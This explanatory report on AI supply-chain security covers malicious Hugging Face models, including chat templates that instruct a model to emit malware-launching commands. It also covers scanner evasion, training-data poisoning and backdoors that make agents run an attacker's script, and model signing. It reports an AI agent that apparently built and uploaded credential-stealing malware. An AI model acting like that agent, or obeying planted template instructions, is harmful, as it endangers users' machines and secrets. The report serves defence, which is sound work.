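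Two of the five files came from an account called Mir2k, which had added a Windows program to the end of each one. The program could spy on and control a computer. The account uploaded the files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of code. If the user copied that line into PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

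The other three, from an account called timdedid, were identical copies of a small Qwen model. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack works only if the model obeys and has a tool for running commands, as many coding agents do. Malspark could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

Düzgün reports more than 2,400 victims in the headline but acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading the files was not enough to infect anyone. Downloads rose from 1,502 to 2,428 in the day after the scan, mostly for Mir2k's two models, so perhaps half of that account's 1,946 downloads came after it had changed the templates. Earlier copies contained the spying program but not the instruction that would lead a user to start it. The number of infected computers is unknown (Cornelißen,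 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*).

The search was also narrower than the total of 3.3 million suggests. About 7% of the repositories, or 226,310, held GGUF files, and Malspark found five malicious repositories among them, roughly one in 45,000. The published accounts don't describe any search for malicious pickle instructions or custom loading code. Models in other formats keep their chat templates in separate files, and it isn't clear how many of those files the scan included.

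Even within GGUF files, the scan could miss hidden data. Malspark showed in the laboratory that an attacker can hide data among the weights, in blocks that the model multiplies by zero. Reading only the header and the end of the file would not reveal it. The hidden data still needs a command to start it, and a template check might catch that command unless the attacker put it in a separate script or on the model's web page.

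The date also affected the results. A check of templates alone would have passed Mir2k's models on 25 November. The scan covered only what was public on the 26th, so it could not count attacks that Hugging Face had already removed, including one from two days earlier.

### The fake Privacy Filter and a thief that robbed itself

The best-known case of 2026 relied on a malicious script rather than a malicious model file. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository included a script that downloaded and ran a password stealer on Windows. The instructions told users to run this script. Neither a safe format for the weights nor a scanner that opened only model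 files would have protected them.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer thought the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The attackers had a reason to inflate them, because a high count moves a repository up the list and makes it look trustworthy. The download total is a hundred times larger than Malspark's, but the number of people reached may not differ by as much. Researchers later found six more repositories with a similar script.

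A malicious model that JFrog discovered in November combined all three ways of running code from a model. A new account had published it on the 24th as a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), summarising JFrog's analysis, reports that the settings pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template tried to escape from the program that ran it. The code collected passwords and keys from the computer, including any Kubernetes token.

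JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model while working for someone JFrog could not identify. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine, and the code published the agent's own API key and database password on Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else had run the code.

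Current software would have blocked two of the three routes. PyTorch 2.6 and later reject the pickle files by default, and Transformers runs chat templates in a restricted environment. Some other programs that serve models don't restrict templates this way. The malicious Python files would still have run for anyone who had turned on trust_remote_code.

The code saved what it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, which is a particular problem for the hospital group. Any team that downloads models would probably have Hugging Face on its list of permitted addresses, so this code, unlike the LiteLLM malware, could have got past even a short list. The group should therefore let its machines download from Hugging Face but block them from uploading, or have a separate machine do the downloading.

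### Safe formats, restricted loading and isolated machines

A safetensors file contains the names and sizes of a model's tables of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The format has no instruction for running a function, so opening the file can't start a program the way opening a pickle file can. The loader also rejects any file with data after the last table, which would have stopped Mir2k's method of hiding a program.

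If the image model the hospital group wants is available in Safetensors, the group should choose that version. It still has to check what else is in the repository, because a model with safe weights may come with custom loading code, a malicious template or a script that users are told to run. For a language model, the group can supply a template it has reviewed instead of the one that came with the model. llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models locally, allow this.

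Many older models exist only as pickle files. A restricted loader opens these files but lets them import only functions on an approved list. PyTorch's default setting and the research system PickleBall both work this way. Some harmless models fail to load because they need functions that are not on the list. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless models in its evaluation, or about 20%.

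The failures were concentrated in YOLO models, which find objects in images and which the hospital group might well want. Of 51 YOLO models, 36 failed. When such a model won't load, an engineer may be tempted to turn the restriction off.

She could instead convert the model on an isolated machine, like the one for testing new packages but with no network connection. She copies the pickle file over, opens it, saves the weights as Safetensors and moves only the new file to the training area, where a standard library loads it. She then erases the isolated machine. If the pickle file contained a password stealer, the stealer would run but find nothing to take and have no way to send anything out.

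Malicious code on the isolated machine could still interfere with the conversion, for example by changing some weights or writing a different kind of file under the expected name. The training area should therefore accept only files that the Safetensors loader can read. This check keeps programs out, but it can't detect harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

The group should also pin the model by its hash, as with packages. A team that checked Mir2k's template on 24 November and downloaded the model again on the 27th would have received a different file. Hashes also help identify copies of known malicious files. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Cornelißen found one of timdedid's models still available through Ollama's site, with the same hash as the malicious file.

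### What the scanners miss and what they flag by mistake

Hugging Face runs several scanners that examine model files before anyone opens them. One, PickleScan, reads a pickle file's instructions and compares the functions they import with lists of dangerous and safe functions.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that PickleScan had missed. Their author had compressed the files in an unusual format and damaged the list of instructions partway through. PickleScan reported an error at the damaged point but didn't flag the files as dangerous. Python carries out the instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before it reached the damage. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), screenshots of the deleted pages suggest the models had been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed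 them and improved PickleScan's handling of damaged files. More generally, ReversingLabs pointed out that a list of dangerous functions can't include ones nobody has thought of yet.

Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on pickle files from Hugging Face and on files built to evade detection. The table shows how many files each scanner could examine and how often it raised a false alarm.

| Scanner | How it judges an imported function | Files it could examine | Harmless files it flagged |
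|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Flags functions on a list of dangerous ones | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Uses lists of both dangerous and safe functions | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Flags everything not on a list of safe functions | 98.3% | 99.6% |

In the same test, PickleScan missed none of the malicious files that it managed to examine. However, one group of malicious files used packaging that PyTorch can open but none of the three scanners can. A team that treats "could not scan" as "no threat found" would let all of these files through.

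DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, tries to fix both problems. It locates the pickle instructions in the same way as the software that will load the model, so it checks the same instructions that will run. It then follows them step by step without carrying out the dangerous ones. It judges a function by how the file uses it rather than by its name, because a function that fetches part of an object may be necessary for rebuilding a YOLO model and dangerous elsewhere.

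On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO examined every file, caught all the malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. These results are impressive, but the researchers who designed the scanner also chose the test set. The 92 malicious models are too few to rule out a miss rate of around 3%, and an attacker who can study DITTO may find a way to evade it that none of those models used.

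The difference between 0.7% and 25% matters a great deal on a real hub, where malicious files are far rarer than in the test set. Suppose that 10 out of 9,544 pickle files are malicious and that a scanner catches all 10. The number of false alarms is:

false alarms = harmless files × false-alarm rate

At a false-positive rate of 25%, the scanner flags about 2,400 harmless files along with the 10 malicious ones. At 0.7%, it flags about 67 harmless files, which a small team could examine in a week or two. Qin and colleagues' survey included 8,859 pickle files with a usable scan result from Hugging Face. The site marked 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe", but the researchers classed all 21 as harmless. Engineers who see a warning on a third of such files will probably start ignoring the warnings.

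Ordinary virus scanners don't reliably catch malicious model files. According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's documentation says that its virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. Even a compact copy of a nine-billion-weight model like Mir2k's is more than twice that size. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the five models that Malspark found. Malspark has published its own tool for checking GGUF files, but Cornelißen advises users to read the tool's code and preferably run it in isolation. The same precautions make sense for any new scanner, given what happened with Trivy.

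### How widely developers still use unsafe models

Safetensors has been available for years, but pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of the 10,023 repositories they examined, all of which were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The publishers included NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI, whose most popular pickle model had 7.2 million downloads a month. Banning all pickle files would therefore prevent the hospital group from using some reputable models unless it converted them first.

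*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) looked for software that uses suspicious Hugging Face models. The researchers started with 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They searched GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in at least one project. The names appeared in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 projects. The researchers also counted 185 software packages, over 1,200 public applications and 419 models adapted from the flagged ones.

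One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had been downloaded more than 655,000 times. Its name appeared in 449 projects, and others had trained 24 more models from it, some of which inherited the unsafe format. As with LiteLLM, a developer can depend on the original model without knowing it.

These numbers don't mean that thousands of projects are running malware, because Protect AI flags models for unsafe features as well as for proven attacks. The scanner tests show how easily a harmless pickle file can look suspicious. A project's code may also name a model that nobody loads.

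Nguyen and colleagues also analysed the code around the model names in 1,156 files to see how developers load models. More worryingly, none of the recurring patterns they found included a check of where the model had come from or any attempt to clean it. Developers often relied on the loading library's default settings or switched its protections off. By using unsafe models that aren't malicious, developers learn the same habits that attackers rely on when they distribute malicious ones. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work by Di Gregorio and colleagues, who found that existing protections are often partial and leave much of the responsibility to users.

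### Low risk or weak detection

Few of the known malicious models appear to have reached many people. The table covers the main cases since 2025, including a fake Qwen2 model that consisted of a 10-kilobyte pickle file. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), every scanner on the site had either passed that file or not yet finished scanning it.

| Case | Found | Time online | Reported downloads |
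|---|---|---|---|
| Two damaged pickle models | February 2025 | Apparently over eight months | Not known |
| Fake Qwen2 | March 2026 | Three days | 108 |
| Fake Privacy Filter | May 2026 | Under 18 hours at the time of the count | About 244,000, probably inflated |
| The agent's fake models | November 2026 | Less than a day | Not known |
| Mir2k's models | November 2026 | At least five days | 1,946 |
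| timdedid's models | November 2026 | Not known | 482 |

The risk is probably low. Several security companies constantly search Hugging Face and gain publicity from every discovery, so a large attack would be hard to hide for long. Some of the suspicious files also seem to be experiments. A ReversingLabs researcher thought the two damaged models looked like a test of a new method, although they did give an outsider control of the computer.

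Criminals also use Hugging Face in ways that are easier than building a malicious model. In late November 2026, JFrog found 3,501 pages on the site that advertised cheats for computer games and led visitors to a password stealer elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The attackers only needed visitors to paste a command into their own computers.

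The short times in the table are weak evidence because they cover only attacks that somebody found. The two damaged models show that a malicious file can stay up for months, and researchers found them because they were looking for that kind of file. A victim whose cloud password is stolen may never connect the theft to a model opened weeks earlier.

Counts also vary with the definition of "malicious". *Canary*, another audit of GGUF chat templates, reports 24 malicious ones among 185,000 models, or about one in 7,700, which is nearly six times Malspark's rate. The searches may have taken place at different times, and *Canary* may include test files that Malspark's reviewers removed. *Canary*'s definition is also broad enough to cover a template that suppresses part of an answer. Protect AI's list of nearly 17,000 flagged models is longer because it covers much more than working attacks. None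 of these numbers can be used as the probability that a particular download is malicious.

Attacks on anyone who happens to download a model seem rare, especially among well-known models from established publishers. There is much less evidence on how common attacks on a chosen victim are. The second model JFrog found searched for settings that looked like those of one particular model-serving system. An attacker who wanted the hospital group's scans could publish a convincing medical image model, send one engineer a link and delete the repository the next day. The model would have a single download, and a monthly scan of the whole hub would probably miss it.

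The hospital group can't determine how common such attacks are, but it can convert every outside model on an isolated machine anyway. It may open only a handful in a year, and each conversion takes a few hours at most. A company whose researchers try dozens of models a week would find this much harder. It would do better to automate the conversion and offer researchers a private collection of checked models, so that the safe copy is also the easiest to get.

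## Poisoned data and the 250-document experiment

Converting a downloaded model to Safetensors removes any program hidden in the file but keeps every weight, including any that someone has trained to make the model misbehave. An attacker can do similar damage without uploading a model, by planting text where developers collect training data. In an experiment published in October 2025, about 250 poisoned documents put a backdoor in models of every size tested. This result challenged the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which had made larger datasets seem to offer some protection.

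### Seventy-two poisoned models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national centre for data science and AI) collaborated on the work. Davies and Gal (2025), who announced it on 9 October under the same title, also credit a research group at Oxford.

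The team normally trained its models on about 20 tokens per weight, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. For the two smaller sizes, it also trained models on half and twice that amount. It inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. These documents taught the model to write nonsense whenever the trigger appeared. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could put such a trigger on web pages to make a model useless when it retrieves them. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the first stage of training, without teaching the model any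 further task.

To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, while continuations without the trigger stayed normal. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

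The results were similar, but not identical, across model sizes. With 250 documents, Anthropic's charts show an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the larger ones. With 500 documents, all four models finished with increases between about 355 and 460. The larger models were no safer, even though they were trained on up to twenty times as much clean text.

### Why a fixed number changes the risk

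The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Their share of the largest model's training data was therefore:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of its training data. Souly and colleagues note that earlier research had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data. The table shows how many documents of this length an attacker would need to reach 0.1%, and includes Olmo 3's final blend for comparison.

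| Training data | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 5.93 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | About 3.5 million | 0.000007% |

If a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training documents that are poisoned, an attacker's work grows with the dataset, and the largest developers are the safest. If it depends on the number, the work stays the same however large the dataset is, and one person with a language model could write 250 documents in a day. A developer building a larger dataset also collects from more places where someone could plant a document.

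Anthropic thinks the finding helps defenders more than attackers. It argues that attackers already found it harder to get chosen material into a dataset than to produce enough of it, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could just make that page longer. The argument is fair for an attacker who owns a website that developers always collect, but less convincing for one who has to scatter documents across other people's sites and hope that some get through, because the number needed then determines whether the attack is practical.

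### What the experiment left open

Writing nonsense is a simple behaviour for a model to learn. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code, which proved harder to plant in earlier work.

The models were also small by current standards and were trained on little text for their size. Olmo 3's blend has about 185 tokens per weight for its 32-billion-weight model. The highest ratio in the experiment was about 40, and only for the two smaller sizes. The last row of the table is therefore an extrapolation. The team also put its poisoned documents directly into the training data. Cleaning as thorough as Ai2's might have removed a page that ends in several hundred random tokens, though a more careful attacker would write something that looks normal.

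Souly and colleagues taught an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then tested whether this backdoor would survive the kind of later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did not test this on their main models. Further training on clean text weakened the German-switching backdoor slowly, and training on 2,000 German questions with English answers almost eliminated it. But those examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer can prepare such examples only for behaviour it already suspects.

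### Backdoors that survived clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more harmful attack. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. This later training had three stages: examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The attack succeeded if the agent responded to the trigger with a command to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time without altering the model again.

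One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur on that company's machines without the attacker's help. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the punctuation trigger, the largest agent did so for only 10.5%. These rates are higher than they would be with a single attempt, but an agent in daily use might well encounter the trigger 32 times.

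The most effective poison read like ordinary technical writing. One document was a programmer's note about a routine repair, which mentioned in passing that a certain file path now required the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues suggest that such documents give the model a false belief, which later training in tool use doesn't correct. Their backdoor may have survived, while the German one almost vanished, because nothing in the clean training contradicted that belief.

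However, the study doesn't confirm the fixed number. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so it could not show whether a larger dataset would have diluted the poison. The main dose was 100 million tokens, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues used. The attack still worked occasionally, perhaps very rarely, on the largest model at a dose of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with a smaller dataset, provides better evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern for backdoors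 that make agents with public weights take hidden actions. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

The number needed therefore depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and on the training settings. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers made the model learn more slowly from each example. So a developer can't assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are harmless. The finding that adding clean data does little to dilute the poison is more dependable.

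### How poison gets into web data

Image datasets such as LAION-400M are vulnerable because they list web addresses, which can change hands. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

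They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the dataset and training an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, they bought several expired domains and recorded the requests without supplying any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

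Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash of every picture. Six of the datasets now do this, and the team added a hash check to the most popular downloading tool. The check reliably detects altered pictures, but it also rejects harmless ones, because websites often resize or re-save their pictures. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the surviving pictures, probably almost all of them harmless. A looser fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep more, but an attacker can design a picture to fool it.

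Wikipedia has a different weakness. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month, copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get the text into the snapshot before anyone removes it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could do this to 6.5% of English articles, if Wikipedia did not block the attacker first. They suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime.

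Hashes don't help against this attack, because the snapshot itself contains the malicious text. They also can't protect a general collection such as Common Crawl, which Carlini and colleagues point out has no trusted earlier copy for comparison.

Comments under web pages are one way to get such text into Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to comment on this many pages:

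250 ÷ 0.0013 = about 192,000

The paper estimates that the attacker would need 100,000 to 1 million pages, which it describes as possible with automated commenting. This would be a large spam campaign, but it assumes that the attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. If the attacker instead needed 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset, the same calculation would give about 119 million pages, which would be almost impossible.

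A developer that repeats pages in its training data could further lower the number of poisoned pages an attacker needs. Ai2 repeated its best-rated web pages up to seven times, so 36 poisoned pages with top ratings could appear about 250 times. Seven copies of one page may affect a model less than seven different pages would, but a developer should still check the pages it repeats especially carefully.

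### Downloaded weights and generated data

An attacker who publishes a whole model has none of these difficulties. They control all its training data, can add as much poisoned data as they like and can test the backdoor before release. The scanners on Hugging Face look for dangerous code, but this kind of backdoor is only in the model's weights. NCSC warns that the risk grows when the supplier doesn't explain how it made the model.

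This matters to the hospital group because the group is starting from someone else's image model. Training that model further on chest scans might weaken a backdoor, but a hidden rule such as "ignore whatever is beside this small mark" might survive if none of the group's scans contain the mark. Choosing a well-known publisher lowers the chance of deliberate tampering, but the publisher may still have collected poisoned data from the web without noticing.

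OWASP suggests using several models, each trained in a separately protected environment, and ignoring any whose answers differ from the rest. The hospital group could adapt two image models from unrelated publishers and send any scan on which they disagree to a second radiologist. Using two models would double the computing and add some work for the staff. The comparison would fail if both publishers had trained on the same poisoned dataset.

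Many developers now train on text written by another company's model, as Ai2 did with reasoning from Gemini and QwQ. NCSC recommended synthetic data in 2022 as an alternative to data from untrusted sources, but it meant methods such as game engines and altered copies of existing examples. Text from an outside language model has its own supply chain. The model may have been trained on poisoned web pages, and the company that runs it could deliberately add poisoned answers.

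Hu and colleagues' method shows how convincing such answers could be. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their poisoned documents across 20 technical fields, with 500 topics in each and up to 50 styles. The documents share no fixed format that a filter could search for. A dishonest supplier could produce examples the same way and mix a thousand of them into a delivery of a million.

A backdoor in the supplier's model is less likely to spread by accident, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. A developer that requests solutions to school mathematics problems will probably never include the trigger. The danger is greater if the developer asks the model to rewrite web pages, since those pages may contain the trigger. The developer should record which model wrote each example and which source text the model used, so that it can remove the affected examples if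 someone later finds a problem.

### Looking for a backdoor and removing it

Ordinary tests are nearly useless for detecting this poisoning. At the largest size, the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in 0.0% of attempts. On copies of the attack prompts without the trigger, the highest rate was 0.06%. At that rate, a tester would need about 5,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

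*SilentCall* found that badly made backdoors are easier to catch, because a model trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones tends to misbehave even without the trigger. Otherwise the backdoor usually stays hidden. Of the 36 models whose poisoned examples didn't outnumber the clean ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. According to *SilentCall*, adding clean data wouldn't prevent the backdoor and would help to conceal it. This casts doubt on OWASP's 2024 advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it.

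Researchers have tried to detect backdoors by searching the training data for odd passages, reconstructing likely triggers and looking for suspicious patterns inside the model. A search for odd passages would probably find the nonsense documents used in the 2025 experiment, but would have much more trouble finding a plausible note about a software repair. NCSC said in 2022 that academics had tested many such techniques but few practitioners used them, and it recommended them only as a last resort. The newer experiments give little reason to be more optimistic about detecting a well-hidden backdoor.

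OWASP's guidance also describes a method that doesn't require guessing the trigger. The developer trains several models on random parts of the data, runs every training example through them and looks for examples on which they disagree. The 250-document result suggests a way to improve this method. Suppose a developer divides the data at random into ten parts, then trains one model on each part and another on all the data. Each part would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. The model trained on all the data would learn the backdoor, but the other ten probably would not. Because the poisoned documents contain the trigger, the models should disagree on them.

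Training ten models of the same size, each on a tenth of the data, would take about as much compute as another full run. The comparison would also produce many false alarms, because the full model would have learned rare facts that hardly appear in the other models' training data. An attacker who planted several thousand documents could get enough of them into every part to poison all ten models. The method therefore seems more useful for a specialised dataset than for a general language model.

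Removing a backdoor can be easier than finding it. In one test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on all the poisoned examples first, then on 100,000 clean examples, which reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Hu and colleagues found that clean training doesn't always work. A developer that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone, so returning to a clean checkpoint is safer if one exists.

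### Defences that a team can afford

The value of checking data by hand depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose the hospital group has 50,000 scans, and someone has changed the diagnosis on 250 of them. If a radiologist compares 500 randomly chosen scans with the biopsy records, the chance of finding at least one wrong diagnosis is:

1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 50,000)^500 = about 92%

Someone who reads 500 random documents from the 9.7 billion web documents that Ai2 kept has about a 1 in 78,000 chance of finding one of 250 poisoned ones. NCSC's advice to audit random labels therefore works well for the hospital group but is almost useless for a web-scale dataset. A developer of large language models has to rely more on choosing its sources. It can't vet the whole web, but it can be stricter about the much smaller datasets it uses for fine-tuning, where fewer than a hundred bad examples may be enough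 to poison a model.

Limits on each labeller's share of the data need rethinking if the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage. If ten people split the 50,000 scans equally, each still labels 5,000 and could mislabel 250 of them. NCSC also recommends having several people label each example. If that is too expensive, a second person could check a random tenth of everyone's work. The checker would find about 25 of the 250 wrong labels, and that many from one labeller would be hard to mistake for carelessness.

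The hospital group can also compare its model with a clean baseline. It knows least about the licensed scans from the foreign university, so it could train one model with those scans and one without, for roughly another $13,000 at the price used earlier, and run both on the university's scans. Ordinary test scans would be less useful, because they probably don't contain the trigger. The model trained without the university's scans will make some mistakes of its own, so a radiologist would have to check the scans on which the two models disagree for a pattern, such as the same mark in one corner.

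Tests run too early can also miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues found little sign of their backdoor straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that the agent uses. The backdoor appeared after the first stage of clean training, so a developer that tests only the pretrained model could approve it too early. NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one, and the hospital group should do the same each time it adds radiologists' corrections.

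Some backdoors will probably get through all of this, so the group should also limit the harm a bad answer can do. An agent that can't connect to unknown addresses can't download the attacker's script. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the model's marks may still notice a tumour the model has been trained to miss.

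## Signed models and records of origin

Nobody can reliably find a well-hidden backdoor by examining a model, so a team that uses someone else's model depends heavily on what it knows about the maker. A digital signature lets the team check who published the model and whether anyone has changed the files since. Provenance records describe the data, code and steps used to make the model. Publishers can sign models with free tools, but most provenance records are still far from complete.

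### How a publisher signs a model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of free software, announced a common format for model signatures. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), one signature can cover a model's weights, settings, tokenizer and datasets together. The tokenizer is the file that tells software how to turn text into the numbered tokens a language model reads. The steps below also draw on *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a Coalition for Secure AI paper edited by people from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters.

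1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file. It can hash portions of a very large file separately to save time.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one.
4. The publisher uploads the signature as a separate file beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were, so the method works with any format.
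5. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
6. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. Every file has to match.

The Coalition wants users to run this check straight after downloading a model and ideally again just before loading it, because someone could alter the files in the user's storage in the meantime.

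Simply listing the hashes on the download page would be less safe, because an attacker who can replace the model there can probably replace the hashes too.

### One altered tokenizer

Suppose the hospital group downloads a signed language model to summarise radiologists' notes. Its tokenizer can include rules that tidy text before it reaches the model, for instance by changing capitals to small letters. An attacker has broken into the download site and added a rule that changes "malignant" to "benign". The weights are unchanged, but the model never receives the word "malignant", so its summaries describe dangerous tumours as harmless.

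The table shows what the group's software finds. The hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Weights, part 2 | 04b9 | 04b9 |
| Settings | e35a | e35a |
| Tokenizer | 91d2 | 5f08 |
| Chat template | b6c7 | b6c7 |

The tokenizer's hashes differ, so the check fails and the group doesn't load the model. If the publisher had signed only the weights, the check would have passed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through unsigned templates. It notes that signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent the attack, but that publishers on open model hubs rarely do so.

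The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but the publisher's signature would no longer match. The attacker could also sign the altered manifest with a different key, which would produce a valid signature from the wrong person. The hospital group therefore has to tell its software whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the reference tool from an open-source signing project, has no default setting for this, because no default would make sense. The attacker might also delete the signature, so the group's software should refuse unsigned models from any publisher that normally signs them.

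### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A publisher can use the same private key to sign its models for years. This is simple and needs no outside service, but anyone who steals the key can sign malicious models in the publisher's name until users stop trusting the key. After a theft, the publisher has to sign its genuine models again with a new key and persuade every user to reject the old one. Sigstore's tool also works with devices that sign files without revealing the key, which makes theft harder.

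Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes signing models with short-lived certificates instead. The engineer or training pipeline first proves its identity through an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues that identity a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log where entries can be added but not changed. Users can still check the signature years later, because they can confirm that the log contains it.

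This method leaves no long-lived key to steal. But someone who takes over the publisher's account or pipeline can request a new certificate and sign a malicious model, much as an infected tool in LiteLLM's pipeline could have requested a short-lived publishing token. The unauthorized signature would appear in the log, where the publisher could find it if someone checked. In October 2025 Sigstore was still developing a program to monitor the log automatically.

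A public log also shows outsiders when a company signs something, which may be awkward if the company hasn't announced the model. The company can run a private copy of the service instead, but then outsiders can't watch for false signatures.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the training data was clean or that the signer was honest. Mir2k could have signed the models that contained hidden spyware, and the signatures would have been valid. A respected publisher could unknowingly train on 250 poisoned documents and then sign the backdoored weights.

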